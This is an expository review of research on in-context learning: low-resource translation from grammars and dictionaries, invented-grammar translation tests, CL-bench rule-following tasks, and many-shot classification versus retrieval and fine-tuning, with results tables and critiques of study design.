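The grammar explanations may have been of so little use in a prompt of 100,000 words because the model never found the rule it needed. In *Read it in Two Steps*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) test finding the relevant rule and applying it separately, using the Zhuang language, and report that finding the rule is one of the main bottlenecks. Šnajdr and colleagues trained and tested their small model with one kind of material missing at a time. Leaving out the two passages of grammar lowered scores by 1.5 points for translation into Kalamang and 0.2 into English. Leaving out the sentence pairs lowered them by 7 to 9 points, and leaving out the dictionary had about the same effect. The difficulty of finding rules weakens this result, because their program chose the grammar passages by the letters they shared with the sentence,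 which is an unreliable way to find a rule about word order.

Pei, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Machine Translation for Low-Resource Languages*, came closer to giving the model the right rule. They worked with Manchu, once an official language of China's Qing dynasty and now critically endangered. It has good dictionaries and several grammars because linguists have long studied it. The researchers matched 26 grammatical features by hand with excerpts from two grammar books. A program then split each Manchu word into its stem and endings, identified the features in the sentence and added only the excerpts about those features to the prompt.

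They built up the prompt one component at a time, keeping the best version of each before adding the next. GPT-4o translated 337 sentences into English, with these chrF scores:

| Prompt | chrF |
|---|---|
| The sentence alone | 21.9 |
| Split into stems and endings | 21.7 |
| With dictionary entries for the stems | 31.8 |
| With explanations of the endings | 32.9 |
| With common phrases from the dictionary | 32.7 |
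| With ten random sentence pairs | 32.9 |
| With ten similar pairs instead | 33.7 |
| With excerpts from the longer grammar | 33.8 |
| With the examples from those excerpts | 33.8 |
| With instructions to analyse the sentence first | 33.4 |

Most of the gain came from the dictionary. Similar sentence pairs added about a point, and random pairs added almost nothing. The grammar excerpts added a tenth of a point but slightly lowered the score on a measure of similarity in meaning. Excerpts from the shorter grammar lowered the scores on all three of the study's measures.

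The order of the steps favours whatever was added first, though. Before the excerpts were added, the dictionary had already given the model some grammar by explaining the Manchu endings. Those explanations raised chrF by 1.1 points, more than the sentence pairs added after them. Only the prompts with excerpts also had a fixed paragraph on Manchu word order. So the study shows that long explanations add little once a model has short ones for each part of the sentence, but not that the model could do without grammatical information. The researchers tested only translation into English, so the model didn't have to form Manchu words correctly.

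Pei and colleagues also checked whether the models had learned Manchu in training. They disguised the language by replacing every vowel with the next vowel and every consonant with the next consonant, so that "amban" became "encep". They changed the dictionary and the sentence pairs in the same way. Most models' scores fell only a little, which means they were mainly using the prompt. The score of DeepSeek-V3, the best model, fell more, perhaps because its Chinese training data contained more Manchu.

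As with NLLB, the examples did not have to stay in the prompt. The researchers used DeepSeek-V3 to translate 42,240 Manchu sentences and trained a model with about 300 million weights on the results. It matched or beat Llama 3 70B, which is more than 200 times its size and had a dictionary and examples in its prompt. Training on only the 3,520 sentence pairs from the dictionary had failed almost completely, because the small model had not already been trained to translate.

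### From five examples to a million tokens

If sentence pairs do the teaching, the next step is to supply many more of them than a grammar book contains. Salim, Carlin and colleagues (2026) did this for Javanese and Sundanese in *Beyond Many-Shot Translation*, using two small models that accept a million tokens. They repeatedly doubled the amount of material, from 128 tokens to the limit. Translation scores (chrF++) rose by about 4 points on average. The gains levelled off after 16,000 to 64,000 tokens, and scores fell once the material filled more than about half of the context window. In some runs, the final score was near or below the score with no examples. Near the limit, one model also wrote much longer answers, a sign that it no longer handled the prompt normally.

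Of the kinds of material tested, sentence pairs helped most and ordinary text in the language helped least. Instructions with answers, written entirely in Javanese or Sundanese with no translations, helped nearly as much as sentence pairs. Both models could already handle the two languages fairly well, so this material may have helped them use what they had already learned. The models had only 7 and 8 billion weights, and the researchers did not select examples to suit each sentence being translated. A stronger model may keep benefiting from much longer prompts.

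Lu, Jhajj and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Machine Translation*, got a more favourable result with stronger models. They tested up to 1,000 sentence pairs in ten languages that have very little text online. Gemini 2.5 Flash kept improving, roughly by the same amount each time the number of examples grew by the same factor. They also compared random examples with examples retrieved by BM25 for each English sentence. These are Gemini's average chrF++ scores for translation out of English:

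| Examples in the prompt | Random | Retrieved |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 34.4 | 36.7 |
| 50 | 37.5 | 40.3 |
| 250 | 40.2 | 41.2 |
| 1,000 | 41.7 | 41.8 |

Fifty retrieved examples did as well as 250 random ones, and 250 retrieved examples came within a point of the best score. The two columns converge at 1,000 examples because the collection had only 1,012 pairs, so both prompts contained nearly the same sentences. Prompts with 50 retrieved examples scored 1.5 points lower on average than prompts with 1,000.

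The gains differed widely between languages. In Tamazight, the first example raised the score by 24.6 points and the next 999 by only 11.0. Without an example, Gemini wrote Tamazight in Latin letters instead of its own script. One example corrected this, so most of the first gain came from showing the model how to present what it already knew. In Oro, a Nigerian language, the first example added 4.1 points and the next 999 added 25.2. Gemini had to learn Oro from the prompt, and kept learning as the prompt grew. With 50 retrieved examples, it scored 38.8 in Oro, 4.4 points below its score with 1,000 examples. Oro is the best case in these studies for a long prompt, although 250 retrieved examples reduced the gap to 1.4 points.

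Lu and colleagues asked a native speaker of Oro to rate Gemini's translations of one sentence. With one or ten examples in the prompt, the output looked like Oro, but the speaker gave it 0 out of 100. The translation became adequate only with 100 examples or more. An increase in low chrF++ scores can therefore reflect plausible spelling in sentences that mean nothing. This is a reason for caution about Gemini's score of 38.9 for translation into Kalamang with 800 words of retrieved pairs, since no Kalamang speaker has rated those translations.

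## Learning from written rules without examples

Aycock and colleagues removed the example sentences from the Kalamang grammar, but the remaining prose still quoted Kalamang words, and their scoring gave little credit for correct grammar. *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction* (Petty, Goe and Linzen, 2026) avoids both problems by using invented pairs of languages. The prompts contain every word and rule of both languages but no translated sentences. The rules determine the correct translation, so the researchers could check whether the model's answer matched it exactly.

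### How one set of rules defines two languages

A synchronous context-free grammar is a list of rewriting rules that build a sentence in two languages at the same time. Petty and colleagues illustrate it with a fragment of English and Japanese:

```
S   ->  < NP VP,    NP VP >
VP  ->  < VB NP,    NP VB >
NP  ->  < I,        watashi wa >
NP  ->  < the box,  hako wo >
VB  ->  < open,     akemasu >
```

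S stands for a sentence, NP for a noun phrase, VP for a verb phrase and VB for a verb. Each rule replaces the symbol on the left with the first half of the brackets in English and the second half in Japanese. Starting from S, five replacements produce a pair of sentences:

| Replacement | English | Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Start | S | S |
| S | NP VP | NP VP |
| First NP | I VP | watashi wa VP |
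| VP | I VB NP | watashi wa NP VB |
| VB | I open NP | watashi wa NP akemasu |
| Remaining NP | I open the box | watashi wa hako wo akemasu |

Only the VP rule orders the two languages differently, putting the verb before its object in English and after it in Japanese. To translate the English sentence, a model has to work out which rules could have produced it and then apply the Japanese half of each. "Context-free" means that a symbol can be replaced in the same way regardless of what surrounds it, so the fragment also produces "the box open the box".

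### Grammars of up to 10,000 rules

The researchers generated grammars of 25 to about 10,000 rules, with made-up words such as "rofxew" that no model could have met in training. The sentences were 3 to 50 words long, and a translation counted as correct only if it was right from the first word to the last. In the main experiment, the verb stood between subject and object in the source language and at the end in the target language. These are the percentages of correct translations for OpenAI's GPT-5 and its two smaller versions:

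| Rules in the grammar | GPT-5 | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 96.7 | 97.5 | 4.6 |
| 117 | 97.9 | 94.6 | 2.9 |
| 837 | 91.2 | 57.5 | 0.8 |
| 4,037 | 75.0 | 8.3 | 0.0 |
| 8,037 | 48.7 | 1.3 | 0.0 |

Three small Gemma 3 models from Google got no sentence right, even with 57 rules.

Longer sentences were also harder. Across all grammar sizes, GPT-5 translated 95% of the shortest sentences (about five or six words) correctly and 73% of the longest (about 36 words). It may have been about as likely to get a word wrong in a long sentence as in a short one. A score of 95% on the shortest sentences implies an error rate of just under 1% per word, and the same rate over 36 words would give a score of about 71%.

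The large grammars are probably less complicated than their rule counts suggest. Petty and colleagues print one 57-rule grammar in full, in which 26 rules build phrases, 11 supply pronouns, articles, other function words and silent markers, and 20 supply ordinary nouns, names, verbs and adjectives. The first two groups total 37 rules, and the larger grammars in the main experiment have 37 rules plus exactly 40, 80, 800, 4,000, 6,000 or 8,000 more. They therefore almost certainly share the same syntax and differ only in how many ordinary words they contain.

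The researchers attribute the drop to the difficulty of keeping track of many rules over long derivations. The counts suggest more narrowly that GPT-5 had trouble finding the right entries in a very long word list. This fits its most common errors, which were choosing a wrong word from the target language, leaving a word untranslated and omitting a word. With the largest grammar, ignoring word order would have raised its score only from 48.7% to 55.8%.

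The same experiment gives another reason to distrust chrF++, because it shows that a model can score in the forties while getting almost every sentence wrong. With the largest grammar, GPT-5 mini's translations scored 44.3, although only 1.3% of them were correct. Gemini 1.5 Flash's best scores for Kalamang were in the same range, but the comparison is loose because a sentence in a natural language has many acceptable translations.

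### Word order, agreement and script

In a separate experiment, the researchers tested three word orders for the target language. With 46 rules, GPT-5 scored between 96% and 100% on all three, including one that puts the object first and the subject last, an order found in less than 1% of the world's languages. With 8,026 rules, it scored between 21% and 25%, again with little difference between the orders.

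GPT-5 nano did much worse when it had to reorder words. With 46 rules, it scored 89% when both languages had the same word order, 12% when the verb moved to the end and 8% when the object came first. In both harder cases, about 80% of its translations contained exactly the right words. It could use a short dictionary but mostly failed to apply a written rule about word order, while GPT-5 could do both.

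The exact scores are less certain than the decline. With 8,026 rules and the verb at the end, GPT-5 scored 21.2% in this experiment, but it scored 48.7% in the main experiment with the same word orders and nearly the same number of rules. The published decimals are consistent with 240 sentences per score, so chance is unlikely to explain the 27-point gap.

Another experiment added agreement, meaning that the verb's ending changes with its subject, as in "I walk" and "she walks". In one of the invented languages, the verb "tor" becomes "torik" after the word for "I" and "toro" after the word for "he" or "she". GPT-5's scores fell sharply whenever either language had agreement:

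| Languages with agreement | 25 rules | 10,000 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 99.6 | 72.9 |
| Source only | 40.0 | 35.8 |
| Target only | 40.8 | 24.6 |
| Both | 44.6 | 33.3 |

The low scores in the source-only case may well come from a fault in the test, such as sentences whose expected translation doesn't follow from the grammar, though Petty and colleagues conclude that models struggle with this kind of grammar. In this case the model only has to drop an ending, yet GPT-5 scored just 40% with a tiny grammar. I suspect the test because GPT-5 mini, which did much worse than GPT-5 in the main experiment, got identical scores to it here with 25, 50, 100 and 1,000 rules.

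The target language's script mattered too. With 8,026 rules, GPT-5 scored 20.8% in Latin letters, 15.0% in Cyrillic and 15.8% in Hebrew. The researchers rank Hebrew below Cyrillic, but this clearly holds only for GPT-5 mini. When they added the dots and dashes that mark Hebrew vowels, every model scored zero at every grammar size, whereas GPT-5 scored 98.3% on the smallest grammar with accented Latin letters. The researchers suggest that models drift towards character sequences that were common in their training. An exact-match test may exaggerate the failure, though, because computers can store the same Hebrew word with vowel marks as different character sequences.

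### Whether this contradicts the Kalamang result

Petty and colleagues show that GPT-5 can use a description of a language's grammar to translate. They present their results as evidence against a strong reading of Aycock and colleagues, in which models learn to translate only from translated sentences. The clearest evidence comes from the experiments on word order. A dictionary entry is arguably a tiny example, since it pairs a word with its translation, but the prompt contained no sentence with the object first, so GPT-5 must have worked out that order from the rules.

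Aycock and colleagues found, more narrowly, that Gemini 1.5 Flash gained little from a linguist's explanations when it already had the book's example sentences. This can be true even if GPT-5 can apply formal rules. The invented grammars are complete and unambiguous, and each word has a fixed counterpart in the other language, whereas the Kalamang grammar describes tendencies and exceptions in prose and leaves many choices to the translator. Aycock and colleagues also found a small benefit when they replaced the prose with a standardised list of grammatical features.

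Both the models and the materials differ. Giving GPT-5 the same invented rules in prose, or giving Gemini 1.5 Flash the formal version, could separate their effects. Petty and colleagues describe their scores as an upper limit on one part of translation, the ability to apply clean rules. They deliberately left out examples, so they can't tell whether a few translated sentences would have helped with the larger grammars.

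### New rules in manuals and invented laws

People more often want a model to follow a manual or a set of regulations than a formal grammar. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 500 sets of documents and 1,899 tasks. Experts invented some of the documents, such as the laws of a fictional country, altered some real ones, and chose others that were very recent and obscure. The input averages about 10,000 tokens and reaches 65,000. Without the documents, a model solved less than 1% of the tasks.

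Each task has a list of requirements, 16.6 on average, and an answer counts only if it meets all of them. In one task, a model has to write a delivery procedure for a drone from the manual of an invented company. The user asks for an urgent delivery of hazardous material in gusting wind, using a command that would skip the safety checks. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused to use the command, which did not exist. But its procedure left out the required request for airspace clearance, as well as the drone's number and destination, so it failed the task with two of the four requirements met.

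Ten models from 2025 solved 17.2% of the tasks on average. GPT-5.1 did best, with 23.7%. It also judged the answers, but human reviewers and two other models each agreed with more than 90% of its verdicts on a sample of 100 answers. Scores varied widely with the type of rule. GPT-5.1 solved more than 40% of the tasks on regulations and technical law, which require finding a provision and applying it, while most models solved less than 15% of those on newly invented mathematics.

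Two later studies improved these scores by having a model write down what the documents teach before it answers. *From Context to Skills* (2026) used short written skills drawn from each document, which raised GPT-5.1's score from 21.1% to 25.8%. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) had the model list the rules its answer must obey, write a draft, check it against the list and repair it. This raised GPT-5.1's score from 22.6% to 28.1%. The list without the checking and repair accounted for well over half of the gain.

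The strict scoring makes the answers look worse than they were. Zhong and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 met 76% of the individual requirements before any help, and 281 of its answers failed only one requirement. If the benchmark allowed one miss per task, GPT-5.1 would have scored about 37%. OpenAI has released several stronger models since GPT-5.1, so 28.1% is a poor guide to what the best current models can do.

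### A map that a model forms but cannot use

Models scored lowest on the CL-bench tasks in which the documents contain data or a simulated environment and the model has to work out the rules. GPT-5.1 solved 18.1% of these, and most models solved fewer than 14%. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues studied a simple version of this problem in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026).

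Researchers arranged 16 or 25 common, unrelated words on a square grid, which they did not show to the model. The prompt contained only a random walk over the grid, a long sequence in which each word is a neighbour of the one before it. In four models whose internal states the researchers could inspect, the numerical representations of the words gradually formed something like a map of the grid, with similar representations for neighbouring words.

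The researchers then tested whether the models could use it. After the walk, the prompt listed up to ten pairs of words that followed a rule, such as the second word being two squares below the first, and the model had to complete a new pair. The four models got about 40% right at best. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, which reason in writing before they answer, did better when the words formed a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. Their walks were only about 1,500 tokens long, so an overlong prompt was not the cause.

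When the prompt listed each word's coordinates, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash easily learned the rule from a few pairs, completing nearly every pair correctly. When asked to describe the structure behind a walk, both models usually named a grid of the right size, but this doesn't show that they knew where each word belonged on the grid.

However, Lepori and colleagues supplied the correct coordinates themselves and did not test whether one model call could produce an accurate map for use in another.

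### Looking up the rules for one sentence

With a written grammar, the question for an isolated step is which rules it needs to see. The 57-rule grammar comes with the sentence "sirlob rofxew livhuj", which consists of a name, a verb and another name. It takes 15 rules to derive:

- three dictionary entries, one for each word
- two silent markers, for the start of the sentence and the present tense
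- ten rules for building phrases, of which only two visibly change the order

One of those two puts the object before the verb, and the other puts the subject last:

```
sirlob   rofxew   livhuj     source sentence
zatpuj   tuvrol   vacfaq     each word translated
zatpuj   vacfaq   tuvrol     object before verb
vacfaq   tuvrol   zatpuj     subject last
```

Searching the grammar for the sentence's three words would find their dictionary entries but not the rules for word order, which contain only symbols such as VP. There are few enough of these rules to include them all in every prompt. With 8,000 ordinary words in the dictionary, a step would need the 37 fixed rules and three entries, or 40 lines instead of 8,037. A 50-word sentence would need at most 87 lines.

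GPT-5 translated about 97% of sentences correctly with only 57 rules in its prompt, so looking up the words would probably recover most of the accuracy it lost with the largest grammar. Petty and colleagues did not try this.

The steps could be smaller still. One call could translate each word and label it as a name, a noun or a verb, and a last call could put the results in order without using the dictionary. Longer sentences contain clauses within clauses. Because the grammar is context-free, a call can translate an inner clause on its own, but an earlier call has to read the whole sentence to find where that clause begins and ends. Agreement makes the division harder, because choosing between "torik" and "toro" requires the subject as well as the verb.

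This works because each word in the sentence can be looked up under its own entry. The rules in a manual are often harder to find. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a model that must record anomalies in a stream of events. The manual requires a particular warning whenever an event number is missing, but the user mentions neither the warning nor missing numbers. The researchers classified more than half of CL-bench's requirements as local rules of this kind, about the form of an answer or the procedure to follow. About 77% of these rules could not be inferred from the question, although nearly all could be traced to the documents.

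That may explain why retrieval did not help. The researchers tried 12 existing methods for searching the documents, reorganising them or checking the answer, and none beat a prompt with the full documents by more than a point. The comparison is rough. All 12 scores are multiples of a third of a point, which suggests a sample of 300 tasks and a margin of error of about 5 points. The researchers' own method did better, but every call in it could still read the full documents, so it does not test isolated steps. Its list of rules covered 94% of the requirements they had classified as local rules. This list could at least give a step the missing-number warning, which a search based on the user's request would probably miss.

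## Classifying queries with thousands of labelled examples

Labelled examples show how people labelled certain messages but include no written rules, and the model has to label a new message in the same way. In Banking-77, the collection of bank customers' messages, some of the 77 labels are close in meaning. For example, "My physical card is not working" is labelled "card not working", while "i cant seem to activate card" is labelled "activate my card".

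Bertsch and colleagues used Banking-77 and four similar datasets to study the effect of increasing the number of examples from one to about 2,000. TREC sorts questions into 6 types, and TREC-fine sorts the same questions into 50. NLU has 68 labels for requests to a digital assistant. Clinic-150 has 151 labels from ten areas of life, including one for messages that fit none of the others. Most of the models had about 7 billion weights. The researchers tested each model on 250 messages per dataset and averaged the results over ten random draws of examples. They blocked any output that was not a valid label, so a model could pick a label that did not appear in its examples.

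### From ten examples to a thousand

Going from 10 to 1,000 random examples raised the accuracy of the Llama 2 version with an 80,000-token window by an average of 36.8 points across the five datasets. The largest gain was 50.8 points.

Part of this gain comes from seeing more of the labels, since ten examples can show at most 10 of the 77 in Banking-77. The model probably also benefited from seeing several examples of each label, because 500 random examples would probably include nearly all the labels, yet it needed 750 to reach 95% of its best accuracy. When the researchers removed half the labels from the dataset, 500 examples were enough to reach that level. On Clinic-150, the same change lowered the number of examples needed from 1,000 to about 460, but on TREC-fine the number needed went up, so the number of labels is only part of the explanation.

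Stronger models needed fewer examples. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B between 50 and 3,000 examples from Clinic-150, this time without blocking invalid labels. Accuracy levelled off early, but the number of invented labels kept falling as the prompt grew. These models were therefore partly learning the names of the labels from the long prompt. A plain list of the 151 names, a page or two long, might be enough for that.

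### A hundred chosen examples or 1,750 random ones

The original Llama 2 has a window of about 4,000 tokens, enough for 100 Banking-77 examples in this test. The 80,000-token version had room for 1,750. Bertsch and colleagues filled both windows in two ways, with random examples and with the examples that BM25 ranked as most similar to the message. These are the best accuracies, in percent, that each combination reached:

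| Dataset | Labels | 4K window, random | 4K window, retrieved | 80K window, random | 80K window, retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | 6 | 82.3 | 90.8 | 90.0 | 94.3 |
| TREC-fine | 50 | 61.4 | 78.8 | 77.2 | 83.9 |
| NLU | 68 | 76.9 | 90.0 | 87.5 | 89.6 |
| Banking-77 | 77 | 56.4 | 93.2 | 88.1 | 94.0 |
| Clinic-150 | 151 | 60.9 | 87.6 | 89.3 | 93.8 |

The first column of scores approximates what an isolated step would achieve with a fixed slice of the material. On Banking-77, that score was 56.4%. Choosing the examples for each message raised it to 93.2% with the same model and window, 5.1 points above the long prompt of random examples. The short prompt with retrieval also scored higher on TREC, TREC-fine and NLU. On Clinic-150, the long random prompt scored higher, with 89.3% against 87.6%. The catch-all label may be one reason, because messages that fit no category need not share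 any words. But with only 250 test messages, a score near 90% has a standard error of about 2 points, so the result on Clinic-150 and the small lead on TREC could both be due to chance.

Retrieval had an advantage in this comparison because BM25 could search the whole Banking-77 training set, while the long prompt of randomly chosen examples held less than a fifth of it. A model with a million-token window could fit the full set and might close the gap.

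Retrieval helps less as the prompt grows. With a single Banking-77 example, retrieving it beat choosing it at random by 51.5 points, since a random example has only about a 1 in 77 chance of carrying the right label. With 1,500 examples, the difference was 4.9 points. The choice of search method also made less difference, and with many examples BM25 and a method that compares meanings gave nearly identical results.

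*Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models* (2024), a study from KAIST and Google DeepMind, extends this to 18 datasets in translation, summarising, reasoning and classification. Using Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B, the researchers compared random examples with four kinds of selection: examples similar to the question, examples as different from each other as possible, examples ordered from easy to hard, and only hard examples. Selection was significantly better than random choice in 18 of 216 comparisons. Choosing similar examples helped mainly when the prompt held few examples. The researchers suggest that a moderately large random sample already represents the data well. By their measure, 64 examples spanned more than 80% of the full dataset's range in nearly every case.

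But the conclusion that selection hardly matters is weakest for classification, which accounts for 13 of the 18 significant improvements. Choosing varied examples helped in 6 of 15 classification comparisons.

A later study of Banking-77 found that using many similar examples can even lower accuracy. In *Test-Time Adaptation via Many-Shot Prompting*, Upasani, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B up to 5,390 examples, which filled its 128,000-token window. With random examples, accuracy levelled off at 50 to 70 per label and ended at 82.3%. With only the most similar example for each label, 77 in all, accuracy was 83.4%, but with the 70 most similar per label it dropped to 67.4%. The researchers attribute the drop to redundancy. If the prompt kept examples with the same label together, that grouping could also be to blame, and a later experiment by Bertsch and colleagues shows why.

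Random examples have a practical advantage. The model can process a fixed set once and reuse the stored result for every message, whereas it normally has to process retrieved examples again each time.

### Fine-tuning on the same examples

A thousand labelled examples are also enough to fine-tune a model. Bertsch and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 with full fine-tuning, which changes all of the model's weights, and with LoRA, which uses less compute by training only a small set of added weights. With few examples, putting them in the prompt generally worked better than LoRA. On most datasets LoRA never matched prompting, even with more examples. Full fine-tuning did best on most datasets, but only with far more examples than the context window could hold. On Clinic-150, neither kind of fine-tuning beat prompting at the same number of examples. The comparison favoured fine-tuning because the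 researchers kept whichever version of the trained model scored highest on the test messages.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Many-Shot In-Context Learning with Dynamic Block-Sparse Attention*, a follow-up from the same group, repeated the comparison with Llama 3.1 8B and LoRA. The prompt held 90,000 tokens, or between 2,400 and 3,450 examples. The full training sets had about 5,000 to 20,000. Accuracies are in percent:

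| Dataset | Labels | Examples in the prompt | Fine-tuned on the same examples | Fine-tuned on the full training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | 6 | 96 | 96 | 96 |
| TREC-fine | 50 | 88 | 83 | 89 |
| NLU | 68 | 89 | 82 | 87 |
| Banking-77 | 77 | 91 | 81 | 91 |
| Clinic-150 | 151 | 92 | 74 | 89 |

The prompt's advantage over fine-tuning on the same examples grew with the number of labels, from nothing on TREC to 18 points on Clinic-150. A plausible reason is that the fine-tuned model has a new output layer, which must learn each label from the few examples of that label, while a model given the examples in its prompt can also use the words in the label's name. Fine-tuning on the full training set matched prompting or came close. As in the translation studies, training could replace the examples in the prompt, but here it needed more examples.

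Once the model had processed and stored the 90,000-token prompt, each question took only about 1.3 times as long as with the fine-tuned model. Preparing the prompt was more than 200 times faster than fine-tuning, but the stored prompt took up 11.1 gigabytes, compared with 0.01 gigabytes for the weights added by fine-tuning. With the older Llama 2 and a prompt a third as long, each question took about four times as long as with fine-tuning.

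*Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025) used records of past experience as examples, and three of them in the prompt worked as well as fine-tuning on 5,000. But performance dropped sharply with more than 900 examples in the prompt, while fine-tuning kept improving with more data. The models had 7 and 14 billion weights, so size alone does not explain why Bertsch and colleagues saw no such drop.

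### Hiding the examples from each other

A long prompt could help in two ways, only the first of which requires the model to read the examples together. The model might compare all the examples with each other as it reads them and work out the boundaries between labels. Or it might store each example more or less separately and look up the relevant ones when it reaches the query.

Bertsch and colleagues tested this by changing what the model could see as it read. A language model stores a numerical record of every token. As it processes a new token, a mechanism called attention draws on the records of the earlier ones. Normally each example can draw on all the examples before it. The researchers divided the examples into blocks and let each block see only itself, the two blocks before it and the first block. The question at the end could still see everything. With eight blocks, the pattern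 looks like this:

```
             Blocks it can see
Block 1      1
Block 2      1 2
Block 3      1 2 3
Block 4      1 2 3 4
Block 5      1 . 3 4 5
Block 6      1 . . 4 5 6
Block 7      1 . . . 5 6 7
Block 8      1 . . . . 6 7 8
Question     1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8
```

On Banking-77, blocks of 50 examples were enough to reach 95% of the accuracy the model achieved when every example could attend to all the earlier ones. When the researchers fixed the block size at about 10 examples or more, accuracy rose steeply as they added blocks, even though each block could attend to little more than before. So most of the gain came from giving the model more examples to draw on when it answered the question.

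The examples were still far from isolated. With blocks of 50, the last example in a block could attend to up to 199 others. Information could also travel further indirectly, because block 5 draws on block 3's records, which already contain information from block 2. The experiment therefore shows only that the model does not need direct connections between distant examples, not that it could read each block on its own.

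Stricter separation did much more damage. In another run, the researchers used 500 Banking-77 examples in blocks of 50 and varied what each block could see:

| What a block could see | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| All earlier examples | 80.0 |
| Itself, the first block and the two before it | 77.5 |
| Itself, the first block and the one before it | 75.1 |
| Itself and the first block | 62.2 |
| Itself and the one before it | 51.2 |
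| Itself only | 18.7 |

Xiao and colleagues found an even larger drop with 800 examples. Accuracy was 81% with full attention, 34% when each block attended only to itself and the first block, and 2% when each block attended only to itself.

The failures look more like a malfunction than a lack of information, so they may not mean that groups of 50 examples teach almost nothing unless the model reads them together. When blocks had fewer than 10 examples, accuracy was close to zero, and a prompt with many such blocks did worse than a prompt with just one, though extra examples should not make a model worse. Models also tend to direct spare attention to the start of the prompt, which they can't do from a block that is cut off from it. Xiao and colleagues point out that other researchers had to train their models before similar patterns worked. Neither study tested the arrangement that matters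 most for isolated steps, in which the model answers the question in several separate calls, each with one group of examples, and a further call combines the answers.

### What the model looks up

Bertsch and colleagues conclude that the gains come mainly from the model retrieving relevant examples from the prompt when it reaches the question, as BM25 does outside the model. This fits the strong results for short prompts with retrieved examples. It also fits a check in which the researchers included the test messages themselves, with their labels, among the examples. With 250 examples in the prompt, the 80,000-token model gave the right label about 98% of the time, so it was good at finding exact matches.

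In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on five newer models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families. For each Banking-77 message, they compared a prompt of the most similar examples with a prompt of the least similar ones. The similar examples consistently gave better results, as the lookup explanation predicts, but the same method failed on mathematical problems.

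Lookup can't fully explain how the model uses the examples. When Bertsch and colleagues grouped 1,169 examples from Clinic-150 by label, with about eight per label, accuracy fell by 25.7 points. If the model stored every example independently, their order would hardly matter. The researchers think that an example becomes useful only when the model has seen differently labelled ones nearby. For instance, a message about a card that won't activate is more informative about its label when it follows one about a card that has stopped working. Random order places such contrasts close together, which would explain why blocks of 50 are enough.

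Xiao and colleagues got a similar result when they grouped like messages into blocks instead of filling the blocks at random. Accuracy on Banking-77 fell from 82.0% to 69.6%, and swapping a tenth of the examples between blocks raised it only to 74.0%. In this test a search also chose which blocks the model saw, so the grouping affected which examples it received as well as how it processed them.

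The damage from sorting may also come from models' tendency to favour the label they saw last, since a sorted prompt ends with a run of one label. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, traced how three models with 3 to 4 billion weights label sentences. They found a group of components that works against the most recent label. Switching those components off left the model biased towards it. A long run of the same label might be more than these components can correct, but nobody has tested this on sorted prompts.

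Gao and Gao also give the most detailed account of the lookup itself. Their prompts had up to twelve sentences of two kinds, such as ones about animals and ones about food, each followed by an arbitrary label such as "foo" or "bar". At each label, the model stored the label's identity together with the kind of sentence before it. When it reached the question, it identified the new sentence's kind, compared this with the stored kinds and copied the matching label.

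The evidence for this comes from running two prompts that differed in one detail and copying parts of the model's internal state from one run into the other. In Qwen3-4B, when the prompts differed by a swap of labels, copying only the part that holds the label's identity reproduced 86% of the effect on the answer. When an example's sentence was replaced with one of the other kind, most of the effect went through the part used for matching. Replacing a sentence with another of the same kind hardly changed the answer.

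This last result refines the idea of lookup, because the model matched the new sentence to examples by topic rather than by finding the most similar sentence. It had already learned in training how sentences about animals differ from sentences about food, so the examples only had to show which label went with each topic. The same may be true for an intent such as "card not working", since the model has learned roughly what the words mean. But with 77 overlapping labels, the examples also have to show where one intent ends and the next begins, which the study did not cover.

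*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), a report on a model built for Indian languages, provides further evidence that the model doesn't depend on finding one particular example. As the input grew from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, the base model's score for many-shot classification rose from 59.2 to 81.7, while its score for recalling specific items from the input fell from 95.9 to 14.0. Repetition in a long prompt may make up for poor recall, because a model that can't reliably find a single item can still label a message well if any of dozens of suitable examples will do.

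### What holds for newer models

*Learning how to Forget*, a paper on saving memory, provides the clearest recent evidence. It gave Qwen3-4B 128,000 tokens of examples, with numbers as labels, but let the model keep only about 32,000 tokens in memory at a time. In one version, the model kept the start of the prompt and the most recent tokens and discarded the rest. After training with this limit, it scored about 92% on Banking-77, compared with 91.4% for a model that kept everything. Both scored about 97% on Clinic-150.

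So by the time the model reached the question, the most recent quarter of the examples was about as useful as the whole set. The discarded examples may still have had some influence, because the model had read later examples while earlier ones were still in memory. The model also had to be trained with the memory limit. When the researchers trained it with full memory and imposed the limit only in the test, its score on Banking-77 fell to between 15% and 65%, depending on the method and settings, and its answers often included long strings of meaningless text. This supports the suspicion that some of the collapse in the block experiments happened because the models had not been trained under those conditions.

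More examples do not always help newer models. Upasani and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 70B did better than the 8-billion-weight model with small and moderate numbers of examples but lost accuracy at the largest number. On a two-label task in *AdapShot* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B's score peaked at 78% with 256 examples and then slowly declined. Two labels give a model much less to learn from examples than 77 do, so extra examples add little.

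The order of examples matters less in long prompts than in short ones, but it still has some effect. Bertsch and colleagues found that shuffling 1,000 examples changed less than half as many answers as shuffling 10. Upasani and colleagues saw the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B vary by 2 to 3% between random orders.

Training a model for long windows may also have drawbacks. In *Information Abundance Paradox*, Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) trained small models on the same amount of text from the same books, varying only the window length. Scores on tests of language understanding and general knowledge peaked at a window of about 2,000 tokens and then declined. They argue that a model with plenty of relevant text in its window has less need to store knowledge in its weights. They saw a related effect when they fine-tuned Qwen3 models on questions accompanied by relevant documents. The models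 became better at using helpful documents but did worse when the documents were missing or misleading.

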